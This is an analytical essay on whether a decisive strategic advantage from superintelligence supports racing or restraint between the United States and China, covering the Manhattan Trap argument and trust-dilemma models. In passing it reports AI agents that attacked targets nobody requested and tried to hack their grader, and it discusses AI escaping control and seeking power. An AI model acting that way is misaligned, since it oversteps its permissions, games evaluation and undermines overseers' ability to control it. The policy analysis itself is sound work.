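# Decisive strategic advantage in national security arguments for slowing AI, and its link to war and coups

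## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and what is a national security argument for slowing AI?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other kinds of power large enough for its holder to dominate the world. The term comes from writing about artificial intelligence, because some researchers expect that the first group to build a sufficiently advanced AI system would gain such a lead. Some writers on national security now conclude from this that the United States must build the system before China does, while others conclude that a government concerned only with its own safety should want to slow or stop the technology, at home as well as abroad.

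The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). On his definition, a project has one when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The definition concerns what the holder could do, and Bostrom treats whether it would suppress its competitors as a separate question. He had in mind any kind of AI project, perhaps a company or a small team, whereas most of the security writing that borrowed the idea puts a state in that position, usually the United States. The advantage required also changes over time. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

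An ordinary economic lead can be long and lucrative without coming close to a decisive strategic advantage. China kept a monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years and made revealing the technique punishable by death. Rome paid high prices for the cloth but remained independent. As a military example, Mateusz, writing at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The United States was stronger than its opponents on every measure, but Mateusz judges that all three wars ended in failure.

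The wars are imperfect evidence, though, because the United States fought them under its own limits on cost and killing. Mateusz includes a similar limit in the most ambitious version of the standard, which requires that the state be able to impose its values at an "acceptable moral cost". Bostrom's definition has no such limit. A government willing to do anything to win would need a smaller lead than one that wanted to limit the harm it caused, so two people who disagree about whether AI could deliver a decisive strategic advantage may be making different assumptions about what the government would be willing to do.

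Advocates of racing seldom use Bostrom's term. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote of "robust military superiority" in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, claims in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz takes them all to mean the same thing, which seems right, at least for asking what follows if they are correct.

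### AGI, superintelligence and the nuclear deterrent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans, though definitions vary. Lindsay (2025) describes the range in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, from human-level ability, through skill at economically useful thinking, to a new form of life beyond the human. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or field mice. They cite a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in which 2,778 experts put the chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%. The estimated dates have moved much closer since then, and a few people hold that AGI is already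 here.

What might carry AI quickly from AGI to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion: rapid AI progress that feeds on itself because AI does the work of improving AI. Bostrom expressed the speed of the process as a ratio:

dI/dt = O / R

I is the system's intelligence, O is the amount of skilled effort going into improving it, and R, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance, is how hard the system is to improve. At first, human engineers supply nearly all of O. Once the AI supplies most of it, every gain in I raises O, which speeds up the next gain. If R stays constant and the AI supplies all of O, growth is exponential. If R falls as the system improves, growth is faster still. In one example, steady human effort has been doubling a system's capability every 18 months. Once the AI contributes as much as the humans do, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold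 in just under 18 months. Bostrom offered these numbers only as an illustration, and he thought it was unclear how R would behave around the human level.

A rival a few months behind at the start of such a process could be too far behind to catch up by the end. This is the usual reason for thinking that a modest lead in AI might turn into a decisive strategic advantage when a modest lead in, say, aircraft would not. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who reply that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production before they change anything.

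A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Missile submarines and mobile launchers provide this capability because an attacker cannot easily find them all. Second-strike capability is the most obvious obstacle to a decisive strategic advantage today, since no state can dominate another that can still destroy its cities. Rendall and colleagues describe the fear that advanced AI could find the submarines and launchers or build a missile defence that stops every warhead. Other analysts think countermeasures would defeat such advances.

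### Three routes to slower AI

Gideon Futerman and Corin Katzke argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. In the second half of 2025, Futerman described three ways governments might come to slow AI. He uses "slowing" broadly, to include both a treaty that halts research and a decision not to speed up when speeding up would have been the default.

General public worries could also slow AI. People fear for their jobs, or they dislike deepfakes, online fraud and what chatbots do to children, and politicians respond with rules that happen to slow the companies down. Futerman's example is President Trump's executive order against "woke AI". He suggests that the order, read literally, might rule out every current model as politically biased, and companies would have to put a great deal of effort into working out how to comply. He thinks such a reading very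 unlikely, but it shows how a rule with no connection to superintelligence could delay it. Publics have held back technologies before, including genetically modified crops in Europe. But angry voters may care only about the products that reach them, and rules on deployment could leave a company free to build far more capable systems and use them internally.

People in AI safety usually imagine a government slowing AI out of fear of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. In this case, the government has come to believe that the AI itself might destroy or disempower everyone. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, recently made a proposal of this kind, to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers do not think that people can prevent superintelligence altogether, only that they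 can slow it enough for the world to get ready. Futerman thinks the same fear led, in a milder form, to Britain's decision to set up its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

National security is the remaining route to slowing AI, and the least intuitive. Here, a government slows AI because its development threatens the survival or power of the state. Futerman's main example is a treaty under which the United States and China would each give up superintelligence and verify that the other had done so. Another example is mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposed form of deterrence in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

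A government worried about existential risk might sign the same treaty for a different reason, and that reason affects how long its commitment lasts. Officials who fear the AI itself have grounds for restraint even when they are sure their country would win a race. Those concerned only with their state's power may lose their reason to hold back once they are convinced that their country can build the AI first, do so safely, and keep control of it. Futerman describes slowing on national security grounds as fragile and places it in what he calls a "valley of doom", where a government understands enough about AI to race but not enough to stop.

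### "China" or "the AI"

Scholars of international relations use the term "securitisation" for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. In the theory, an official or a writer declares that survival is at stake, an audience accepts the claim, and measures that would normally meet resistance become possible. Futerman's example is the loss of civil liberties during the war on terror. The attempt can also fail. In parts of the United States, he notes, economic concerns prevailed over efforts to treat COVID as a security emergency.

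A security argument has to name something to protect and something to fear, and people can disagree about both in the case of AI. Futerman's earlier post *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), published under the forum name Deogin, accuses Aschenbrenner of making the dangerous choice on both counts. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied how great powers dealt with threats to humanity's existence during the twentieth century. By the post's account, Sears found two competing ways of talking about these threats. National securitisation aims to protect the nation through military force, deterrence and the balance of power. What Sears called humanity macrosecuritisation aims to protect the whole species through cooperation, mutual restraint and some limits on sovereignty. When the national version won, governments tended to leave the shared danger in place or make it worse. Futerman's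 example is the Baruch Plan, the American proposal after the Second World War to put atomic energy under international control, which failed even though the governments involved acknowledged what nuclear weapons could do.

What to do about AI depends on whether the threat is China or the AI itself. If the threat is China, the remedy is to stay ahead, and anyone who proposes restraint seems to be proposing defeat. But if the threat is the AI, building it faster brings the danger sooner, whoever builds it. Aschenbrenner raises both concerns, writing that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake" and also asking whether humanity will avoid destroying itself, yet he recommends accelerating. Futerman expects the same dispute over blame after any future AI disaster. If terrorists used an AI model to attack a power grid, a public that blamed the terrorists would probably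 want the authorities to have better AI, while a public that blamed the technology might support limits on it.

Military and intelligence officials do not always name a foreign enemy. Futerman points out that some of the discussion around the Biological Weapons Convention concerned humanity more than any one nation. The national security argument for slowing AI does not fit neatly with either a focus on foreign enemies or a focus on humanity. The nation is still what needs protecting, as it is for Aschenbrenner, but the danger is superintelligence in anybody's hands, including those of an American company or the American government. This is a lot to ask of an official, who would have to regard a domestic project as a threat to the country it is meant to defend.

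### A technology race and a race to superintelligence

Politicians have talked about an "AI race" for years without saying what the winner gets. In a general technology race, countries compete over chips, markets, scientific prestige and military applications. The leader gets richer and more influential, while the country in second place is worse off but survives and can catch up in the next decade. Advocates of a race to superintelligence picture something like a finish line, where whoever crosses first gains a decisive strategic advantage over everybody else.

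Mateusz traces how American debate moved from one idea towards the other. In 2020 a report from the House Armed Services Committee urged the country to win the AI race, which at that time could easily have meant ordinary competition. The more extreme version became prominent in 2024, with the essays by Aschenbrenner and Amodei. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

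Writers disagree about how far this went. Futerman argued in 2025 that US officials still mostly had the general technology race in mind. The Trump administration had called its AI plan "Win the Race", but officials were arguing over export controls and over how much economic dominance was worth, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought national survival was at stake. A year later, Rendall and colleagues wrote that the story of a race already under way had taken hold in the United States, and they quoted Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", though the slogan would fit either kind of race. The evidence that China is racing to superintelligence looks thinner. Rendall and colleagues say that China does not yet appear set on such a race. Mateusz, describing the situation in early 2025, found that the Communist Party was mainly interested in particular applications of AI and in technological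 leadership, which falls well short of seeking to rule the world.

A national security argument for slowing AI depends on this distinction. In a general technology race, a state that slows down just falls behind, so its security officials have good reason to object. They might think differently if they believed that the winner would end up as the only independent state, and perhaps lose its own constitution. Futerman, who wants AI slowed, therefore hopes that officials who follow this argument will believe the more alarming story in full, though he recognises the danger in that.

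Futerman writes that national security arguments for slowing AI often rely on the concept of a decisive strategic advantage, which also produces the "conflict-promoting dynamics" and the strong risk of coups. A state that expects a rival to gain power over everyone has a reason to attack while it still can, and a domestic faction that controls an AI system that powerful might no longer need anyone's consent to rule. Futerman adds that the assumption of a decisive advantage is controversial even within the AI safety community, but without it he finds it hard to see why a security establishment intent on winning would choose to slow down.

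## Why does the national security case for slowing AI depend on this premise?

The national security case for slowing AI is largely a reply to people who want the United States to race. Its main premise, that AI could give a state a decisive strategic advantage, comes from them. The two sides disagree about what a state that accepts this premise and cares only about its own security should do.

### The argument for racing

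In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead can matter in war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched its numbers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, sensors and early stealth aircraft. He expects superintelligence to bring a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in AI could matter as much as the coalition's lead did. He thinks a few months might be enough in a fast intelligence explosion.

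He doesn't expect China to fall behind on its own. It can build power stations faster than the United States can, and he thinks it could easily steal any algorithms it lacked from poorly guarded American laboratories. He calls a treaty "fanciful", because a country that broke it in secret could be decisively ahead within months. He wants the United States and its allies to get there first, by a wide margin. With a two-year lead, they could stop for six months to make sure their systems were safe, which they couldn't do if they were only two months ahead. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it could offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in Chinese affairs and to share the peaceful benefits if China accepted rules on safety and non-proliferation.

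Amodei gave the same task to a coalition of democracies in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He called the result an "eternal 1991", a phrase that Katzke and Futerman highlight in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). It refers to the fall of the Soviet Union, which left the United States as the only superpower. The United States and its allies would permanently keep the position they held then.

Amodei has continued to make this argument and has added further worries. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its models in early 2025, he called export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", a line ChinaTalk quoted when it interviewed him. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he imagines one country's military commanding a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which would leave countries without an equivalent like mice at war with humans. He fears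 a "runaway advantage", since each generation of AI can help design the next, and he wants to deny China chips so that an authoritarian country does not gain that advantage first. A coalition of democracies that achieved predominance in AI could then contain the autocracies. But the same essay lists democratic governments and AI companies, including by implication his own, among those who might abuse the technology to seize power.

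Amodei changed his mind about speed in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slower growth in AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. It proposes that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can. He did not change his mind about China, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He treats the lead as something the United States can partly give up for safety, which is close to Aschenbrenner's view.

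Amodei wants to slow AI down because he fears losing control of it. Katzke and Futerman take on the harder task of persuading someone who thinks only about the security of the state and already believes everything Aschenbrenner says about the strategic advantage AI would give the winner.

### The Manhattan Trap

The title of Katzke and Futerman's paper refers to the project that built the atomic bomb. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a short version of the paper, opens with the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. The monopoly gave the country enormous influence, but the arms race that followed brought it closer to destruction than it had ever been. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at between one in three and one in two.

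Their argument about superintelligence has the following steps:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, which is Katzke and Futerman's term for the power to defeat any rival state, including a nuclear-armed one.
2. States act rationally, put their own survival first, and understand what superintelligence would do for whoever built it.
3. A rival that sees such a project under way will therefore regard it as a threat to its existence, and may attack to stop it.
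4. If the project gets through that danger, its builders will have made, in a hurry, a system stronger than any army, and they may lose control of it.
5. If they keep control, the few people in charge of the system will be able to overpower everyone else in their own country as well.
6. A state that puts its survival first should therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence, provided it can be confident that its rivals are holding back too.

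Supporters of racing to build superintelligence assume that it would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and well informed. Katzke and Futerman derive the rest of their argument from these assumptions. Their view of states comes from defensive realism, a theory of international relations in which states mainly try to prevent threats to themselves and do not seek expansion for its own sake. This fits the usual argument for racing, which is that the United States must build superintelligence to stop China from getting it first. Supporters seldom argue that the United States should want to rule the world.

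War, loss of control and the concentration of power are successive barriers, and a state has to get past all three to win anything worth having. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate the chances, but if, for illustration, a state had an 80% chance of getting past each barrier it reached, its chance of getting past all three would be about 51%. Someone who thinks each danger is fairly unlikely might therefore still conclude that the race is not worth the risk.

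The concentration of power fits the national security case less neatly than the other two dangers. A state that survives as a dictatorship has still survived, so by the standards of defensive realism it has not been defeated. Officials will count the loss of democracy as a defeat only if they also care about how their country is governed. Katzke and Futerman can reasonably assume this of American racers, who say they want to win to protect liberal democracy. The leaders of an autocracy would need a different reason to worry, perhaps the fear that whoever ran the project might depose them.

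### Why the advantage must be sudden and must defeat nuclear weapons

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it both improved military power very quickly or in one leap and defeated nuclear deterrence.

If the improvement were gradual, other states could start their own projects and stay roughly level. Knowledge and equipment would spread across borders, as they did in the Industrial Revolution, and a country could remain competitive without being at the front. States that were falling behind would also notice, and could intervene long before the leader became unbeatable. For these reasons, Katzke and Futerman think a leader is less likely to pull away through steady gains, though they allow that it might happen. They write about superintelligence rather than AGI because a country might benefit from AGI mostly by spreading it through its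 economy, in which case being first to invent it might matter less.

If China kept its nuclear second-strike capability after the United States built superintelligence, the American advantage would not be decisive. China would have much less reason to attack beforehand, because it could still deter the United States afterwards. The danger of war in the Manhattan Trap therefore comes from the expectation that China's deterrent is about to fail.

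The claim that the leap would be sudden is in some tension with the claim that it could lead to war. The more sudden the leap, the less a rival would see beforehand, and the more its leaders would have to rely on a forecast when deciding whether to risk war. Katzke and Futerman deal with this by assuming that states are well informed. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that real policymakers would be, because policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may well dismiss it as science fiction. They think a rival would be more likely to risk war if it could see that an intelligence explosion had begun, but by then there might be little time to act.

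Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might race without provoking a war. First, the rival might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing, and by the racers' own argument the United States would have no reason to race either. Second, the United States might hide its project. Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely to work because the project would need so much electricity, construction and specialist staff, and they point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Third, the rival might hold off from attacking because it thought it could win the race, but that would require a dangerously close race. Spying makes a close race more likely and gives the rival less reason to bomb the laboratory, because it can steal the results, but the United States would then be paying for its competitor's research.

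This last possibility is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner. He wants a lead of about two years because a close race would leave no time for safety, but a lead that long would probably convince China it was losing. He writes that, at least at first, "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous", and that states will want to disable an enemy's computing clusters before falling permanently behind. He hopes that an offer to share the benefits would persuade China not to attack. China would then have to rely on promises from a country that would soon be strong enough to break them. Aschenbrenner could answer that China would have no better choice, but Chinese leaders might think that attacking was better.

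### What an internal critique can prove

Katzke and Futerman call their argument in "The Manhattan Trap" an internal critique. They assume what their opponents believe and try to show that it leads to a conclusion those opponents would reject. They say they do not argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, or that states are rational and informed. A reader could therefore accept every step of the argument and still think that superintelligence will never give anyone such an advantage.

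This makes the argument hard for a racer to escape. Aschenbrenner could deny the danger of war by saying that China would keep its deterrent, but he would then lose his main reason for urgency. The dependence on this premise also limits who else the argument can persuade. A general who thinks of AI as a useful new technology, like radar, does not rely on the argument for racing, and the paper, as an internal critique, offers no evidence that he is wrong about AI. Someone would have to convince him of the premise before this argument could persuade him to support a treaty.

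Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, has also argued against the "entente", Amodei's term for a plan in which a coalition of democracies gets ahead in AI. Tegmark says the plan is against American national security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

### How the premise raises the risk of losing control

People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer meaningfully constrain it, even if it starts to act in ways they did not intend. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is. They argue that anyone who believes AI would give a decisive military advantage must think the risk greater than someone who does not, because if that premise is true, loss of control is both more likely and more harmful.

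The danger is severe almost by definition, because a system that can defeat the armed forces of every great power can also defeat those of the country that built it. That country's army might be able to shut down or at least contain a weaker system. Nuclear weapons are terrible too, but they need people to operate them. A superintelligence would act by itself, which would account for much of its military value.

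A superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it were stronger than today's armies, every other advanced AI that existed when it appeared, and any alliance of armies and AI systems that might form against it. Other developers would presumably be close behind, so it would need to have improved extremely fast just before that point. Katzke and Futerman suggest that an intelligence explosion might produce such rapid improvement.

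Fast improvement makes AI systems harder to control, because methods that work on one system may fail on another that is many times more capable, and engineers would have very little time to find new ones. They would also have to specify the system's goals, and a system trained on the right goals can still learn slightly different ones. A small error could matter a great deal, because power is useful for almost any goal, and a sufficiently intelligent system might seek it in pursuit of an aim that looked harmless. The race makes this worse by giving governments a reason to move money and staff from control research to making the system stronger, and to choose quicker and riskier methods. AI Frontiers adds that military secrecy would shut out many of the researchers who might otherwise help.

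The point about severity is very strong, while the point about likelihood is good but less certain because it depends on the advantage coming from a sudden leap. Fast AI research could also produce better control methods. Aschenbrenner suggests that, during the intelligence explosion, the leader might use a large share of its computing power on alignment, that is, on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. But the leader would have to give up some of its lead, which it would be least willing to do in a close race.

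Amodei's recent essay gives some support to the link between speed and control. He writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors, and that this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. His other reason for slowing down is an incident at OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei thinks that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, but the disaster it describes would not require a system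 that could defeat every army on earth.

### Taking the premise away

Suppose superintelligence gives the first country to build it only a modest lead. That country has better weapons and a faster-growing economy, but nuclear deterrence still works and other countries catch up in a few years.

If superintelligence would not give any country a decisive strategic advantage, a rival would have little reason to attack. China would be risking nuclear war with the United States to avoid a disadvantage it could live with. Some danger would remain, because Chinese leaders who wrongly expected superintelligence to make the United States unbeatable would have the same reason to attack as if they were right. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about fear of a nuclear first strike, which could make states quick to attack in a crisis even if the fear had no basis. A lead too small to dominate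 the world could also alarm a neighbour, especially over somewhere like Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. So war is much less likely if the premise is false, but how much less depends on whether governments still believe it.

The danger of losing control depends least on this premise. An escaped system that could not defeat the world's armies might still do enormous harm, as in Amodei's botnet example, and a government would be right to worry about that. But other people would have a chance to fight back with their own armies and AI systems. Without the premise, Katzke and Futerman could no longer say that any system capable of winning the race could also destroy the country that built it if it escaped. They would need evidence of how the system behaved to show that it was dangerous.

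Katzke and Futerman assume that the people controlling the AI system could dominate every other country, and infer that they could also dominate their own. Without that assumption, the Manhattan Trap loses its reason for expecting a coup. But power at home might depend less on power abroad than their argument suggests, because a coup requires much less than world domination. A system that could not defeat China would not necessarily be strong enough to overthrow the American government, but Amodei describes a world in which several powers have advanced AI and none can defeat the others, yet each can repress its own population.

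The national security case for slowing AI depends on this premise more than on any other. Without it, there is only a general technology race, in which a country can tolerate coming second. Slowing down would have obvious drawbacks, including slower growth and weaker armed forces, and a security official would need some other reason to accept them.

Even Aschenbrenner writes that it is highly desirable, but not strictly necessary, for democracies to lead in ordinary military technologies such as stealth or hypersonic missiles, because a country that falls behind in one or two of them can make up for it elsewhere. If AI belongs in the same category, the sensible policy is to keep up without panicking.

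Bauschard (2026) doubts this premise in *The Race to What?*, a critique of Amodei. He asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, and why Amodei gives so little attention to manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics. He thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Yet Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, and he wants democracies to remain strong enough to deter aggression and defend themselves.

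### Accepting the premise and racing anyway

The premise may be necessary for the national security case, but it is not enough. Futerman admits that officials could accept the premise of decisive strategic advantage and still decide to race, and he gives several ways this could happen.

If the United States put its data centres under a mountain or under the sea, officials might conclude that China could not stop the project and that they were free to build. This would address only part of the danger of war, because an attacker could also target chip factories or use cyberattacks, both of which Katzke and Futerman mention. It would not reduce the risk of a coup or of losing control of the system. However, an official who worried mainly about foreign attack might give little thought to the remaining dangers, and one who thought the other risks manageable would have no strong reason to hold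 back.

Futerman thinks a US government that took superintelligence very seriously might also judge that China's government did not, and that China would therefore be unlikely to risk war over it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, he and Katzke had argued that an unaware China would give the United States no reason to race. But a US official could still want to win before China recognised the stakes. Aschenbrenner expects Chinese leaders to take notice as AI companies' revenue and data centres grow, and anyone who agrees may see their present indifference as a temporary opportunity.

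The reaction to Amodei's September essay shows how hard it is to judge what Chinese leaders believe. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that, besides calling for a slowdown, he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". According to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026), the state newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War manual and accused him of trying to contain China's AI development and preserve American dominance. This is weak evidence that Chinese leaders expect superintelligence to decide who rules the world, because a country that cared only about chips and markets would have made the same complaint.

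Fear of a secret Chinese project is the most worrying of Futerman's examples. If American officials suspected that China had data centres that were hidden or too well protected to attack, they could not be sure of restraining it, and if they accepted the premise, they would believe that being second meant losing everything. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be too large to hide, but that this could change if developers learned to train a system across many scattered sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power required. The easier projects are to hide, the less their builders have to fear from an attack, but the harder it is for rivals to check that a treaty is being kept, and so to trust it.

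Exame also reports that Amodei told CBS News the hardest dilemma in his plan was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down. President Trump rejected the plan the day after the essay appeared, saying that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. Like his slogan, this reply is consistent with both ordinary competition and the expectation of a decisive strategic advantage.

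Futerman does not think the case is hopeless. He cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's nuclear missiles. Both governments cared about their own security and still accepted limits on a technology that might have protected them. The Reagan administration's "Star Wars" missile defence programme reopened the question in the 1980s. Futerman thinks its supporters mostly won the public argument, though he does not think they were bound to.

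## Does the premise make restraint rational, or racing?

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required each superpower to give up a possible advantage and rely on the other to do the same. A treaty against superintelligence would require something similar of the United States and China. Whether they could sensibly agree to it depends on what each would gain by breaking it and how sure each could be that the other was complying. People who think a race is unavoidable usually see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue that the two countries would instead be in a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt.

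### Two games that differ by one number

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other side does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Here, cooperating means holding back from superintelligence and defecting means racing to build it. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China. The numbers are illustrative.

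| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **US races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race for AGI or hold back. If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States therefore does better by racing whatever China does. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 10 each by holding back. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) shows that the usual argument for racing implies a game of this kind, but goes on to dispute that argument.

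A trust dilemma can look almost identical. In this version, only the payoff for racing alone has changed, from 12 to 2:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States still does better by racing if it expects China to race, but it now does better by holding back if it expects China to hold back. Joint restraint and a joint race are both Nash equilibria, since neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. Neither country wants to race if the other holds back, but either might race for fear that the other will.

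These seem to be the payoffs Katzke and Futerman intend, although their table is confusing. If the row player's payoff comes first, as is usual in game theory, the table appears to give 2 to a state that holds back while its rival races, and 0 to a state that races alone. Holding back would then be best whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma. But they write that a state should race if its rival does, which fits the numbers only if the column player's payoff comes first.

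### How much trust a state needs

Suppose the United States thinks that China will hold back with probability p. With the payoffs in the second table, holding back is worth 10p on average. Racing is worth 2p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore the better choice when

10p > 1 + p, or p > 1/9

A chance of just over 11% that China will hold back would be enough to make restraint rational. Katzke and Futerman do not calculate a threshold, but they argue that it is lower the better joint restraint is than a joint race. Since they think a race would be extremely dangerous, they conclude that restraint could be rational even if the means of verifying a treaty were far from perfect.

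One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples suggests a much higher threshold. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90% sure that it can control the system. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which will lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. They assume that a realist state counts these as equally bad, because it regards being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. The United States therefore faces a 10% risk of the worst case if it builds the system and a 20% risk if it doesn't, so it builds it, even though it is gambling with the survival of humanity.

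This example can be compared with the tables if any outcome in which the United States survives as an independent country is worth 10 and any other outcome is worth 0. Racing is then worth 9 and holding back is worth 8. If the United States were certain that China would hold back, holding back would be worth 10, so this is still a trust dilemma. But the United States would have to be more than 90% sure that China would hold back before doing the same, and in the example it is only 80% sure, so a state in a trust dilemma can still have good reason to race.

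The example leaves out the other two dangers, war and the concentration of power. If these raised the total risk of racing from 10% to 40%, the United States would need to be only a little over 60% sure that China would also hold back. The trust required depends heavily on how dangerous the race is, and it drops to about 11% only if racing is almost certain to end in disaster.

Katzke and Futerman also suggest that two states could establish trust by showing each other that they are rational, since neither would then have any reason to break the agreement. This seems too optimistic, because in a trust dilemma racing is also rational for a state that expects its rival to race. Each state would need to know both that the other is rational and what it expects.

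### What winning is worth

If failure is worth nothing, the payoff for racing alone is qW, where q is the chance that a state gets through the dangers of the race and W is the value of dominating the world afterwards. If W is 20, twice the value of joint restraint, then Katzke and Futerman's payoff of 2 for racing alone implies that the state has only a 10% chance of success.

If the other payoffs stay the same, a better chance of success makes restraint harder to justify:

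| Chance of surviving the race (q) | Value of racing alone (qW) | How sure a state must be of its rival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | more than 11% |
| 30% | 6 | more than 20% |
| 45% | 9 | more than 50% |
| 60% | 12 | no level is enough |

The trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma once q exceeds 50%, because racing alone is then worth more than the 10 each side gets from joint restraint. At these values, the state would take a 51% chance of getting past all three dangers, as in the earlier illustration, even though it looks like a terrible gamble.

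Assuming a decisive strategic advantage lowers q, because rivals have more reason to attack and an escaped system would be harder to stop. It also raises W, because the winner would gain global dominance rather than a temporary boost to its exports. If W rose from 20 to 40, q would have to fall below 25% before joint restraint became the better outcome. Katzke and Futerman make a good case that the premise increases the dangers, but they don't show that the dangers grow faster than the prize, so we can't tell from the premise alone which game the two countries would be playing.

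Their best reply comes from defensive realism. A state that wants only to be safe has little use for world domination, so it might put W at 12, barely above the value of a treaty that leaves it secure. It would then need a chance of success above 83% to prefer racing alone. But even a cautious official might value dominance more highly, because it would remove every future rival, whereas a treaty must survive each change of government on both sides.

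### What other models find

RAND, the research organisation where Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, has published a model of the race that allows for both games. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first. The winner gets A and the other country gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control or a crisis between great powers. A country's expected payoffs are:

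| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Accelerate** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left-hand side is a country's expected gain, before subtracting the cost, from accelerating while its rival does not. If the cost exceeds that gain, the game becomes what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as a trust dilemma.

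For example, suppose winning is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and the slower country has a 20% chance of winning. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.3 × 80, or 24. A shared danger of 10 would leave the countries in a prisoner's dilemma, while a shared danger of 40 would make restraint stable. A decisive strategic advantage might make winning worth 200 and coming second worth almost nothing. The gain would then be about 60, and a shared danger of 40 would no longer make restraint stable. If AGI brought only an ordinary lead, winning might be worth 60 and coming second 50. The gain would then be 3, and even a small shared danger could deter both countries from accelerating.

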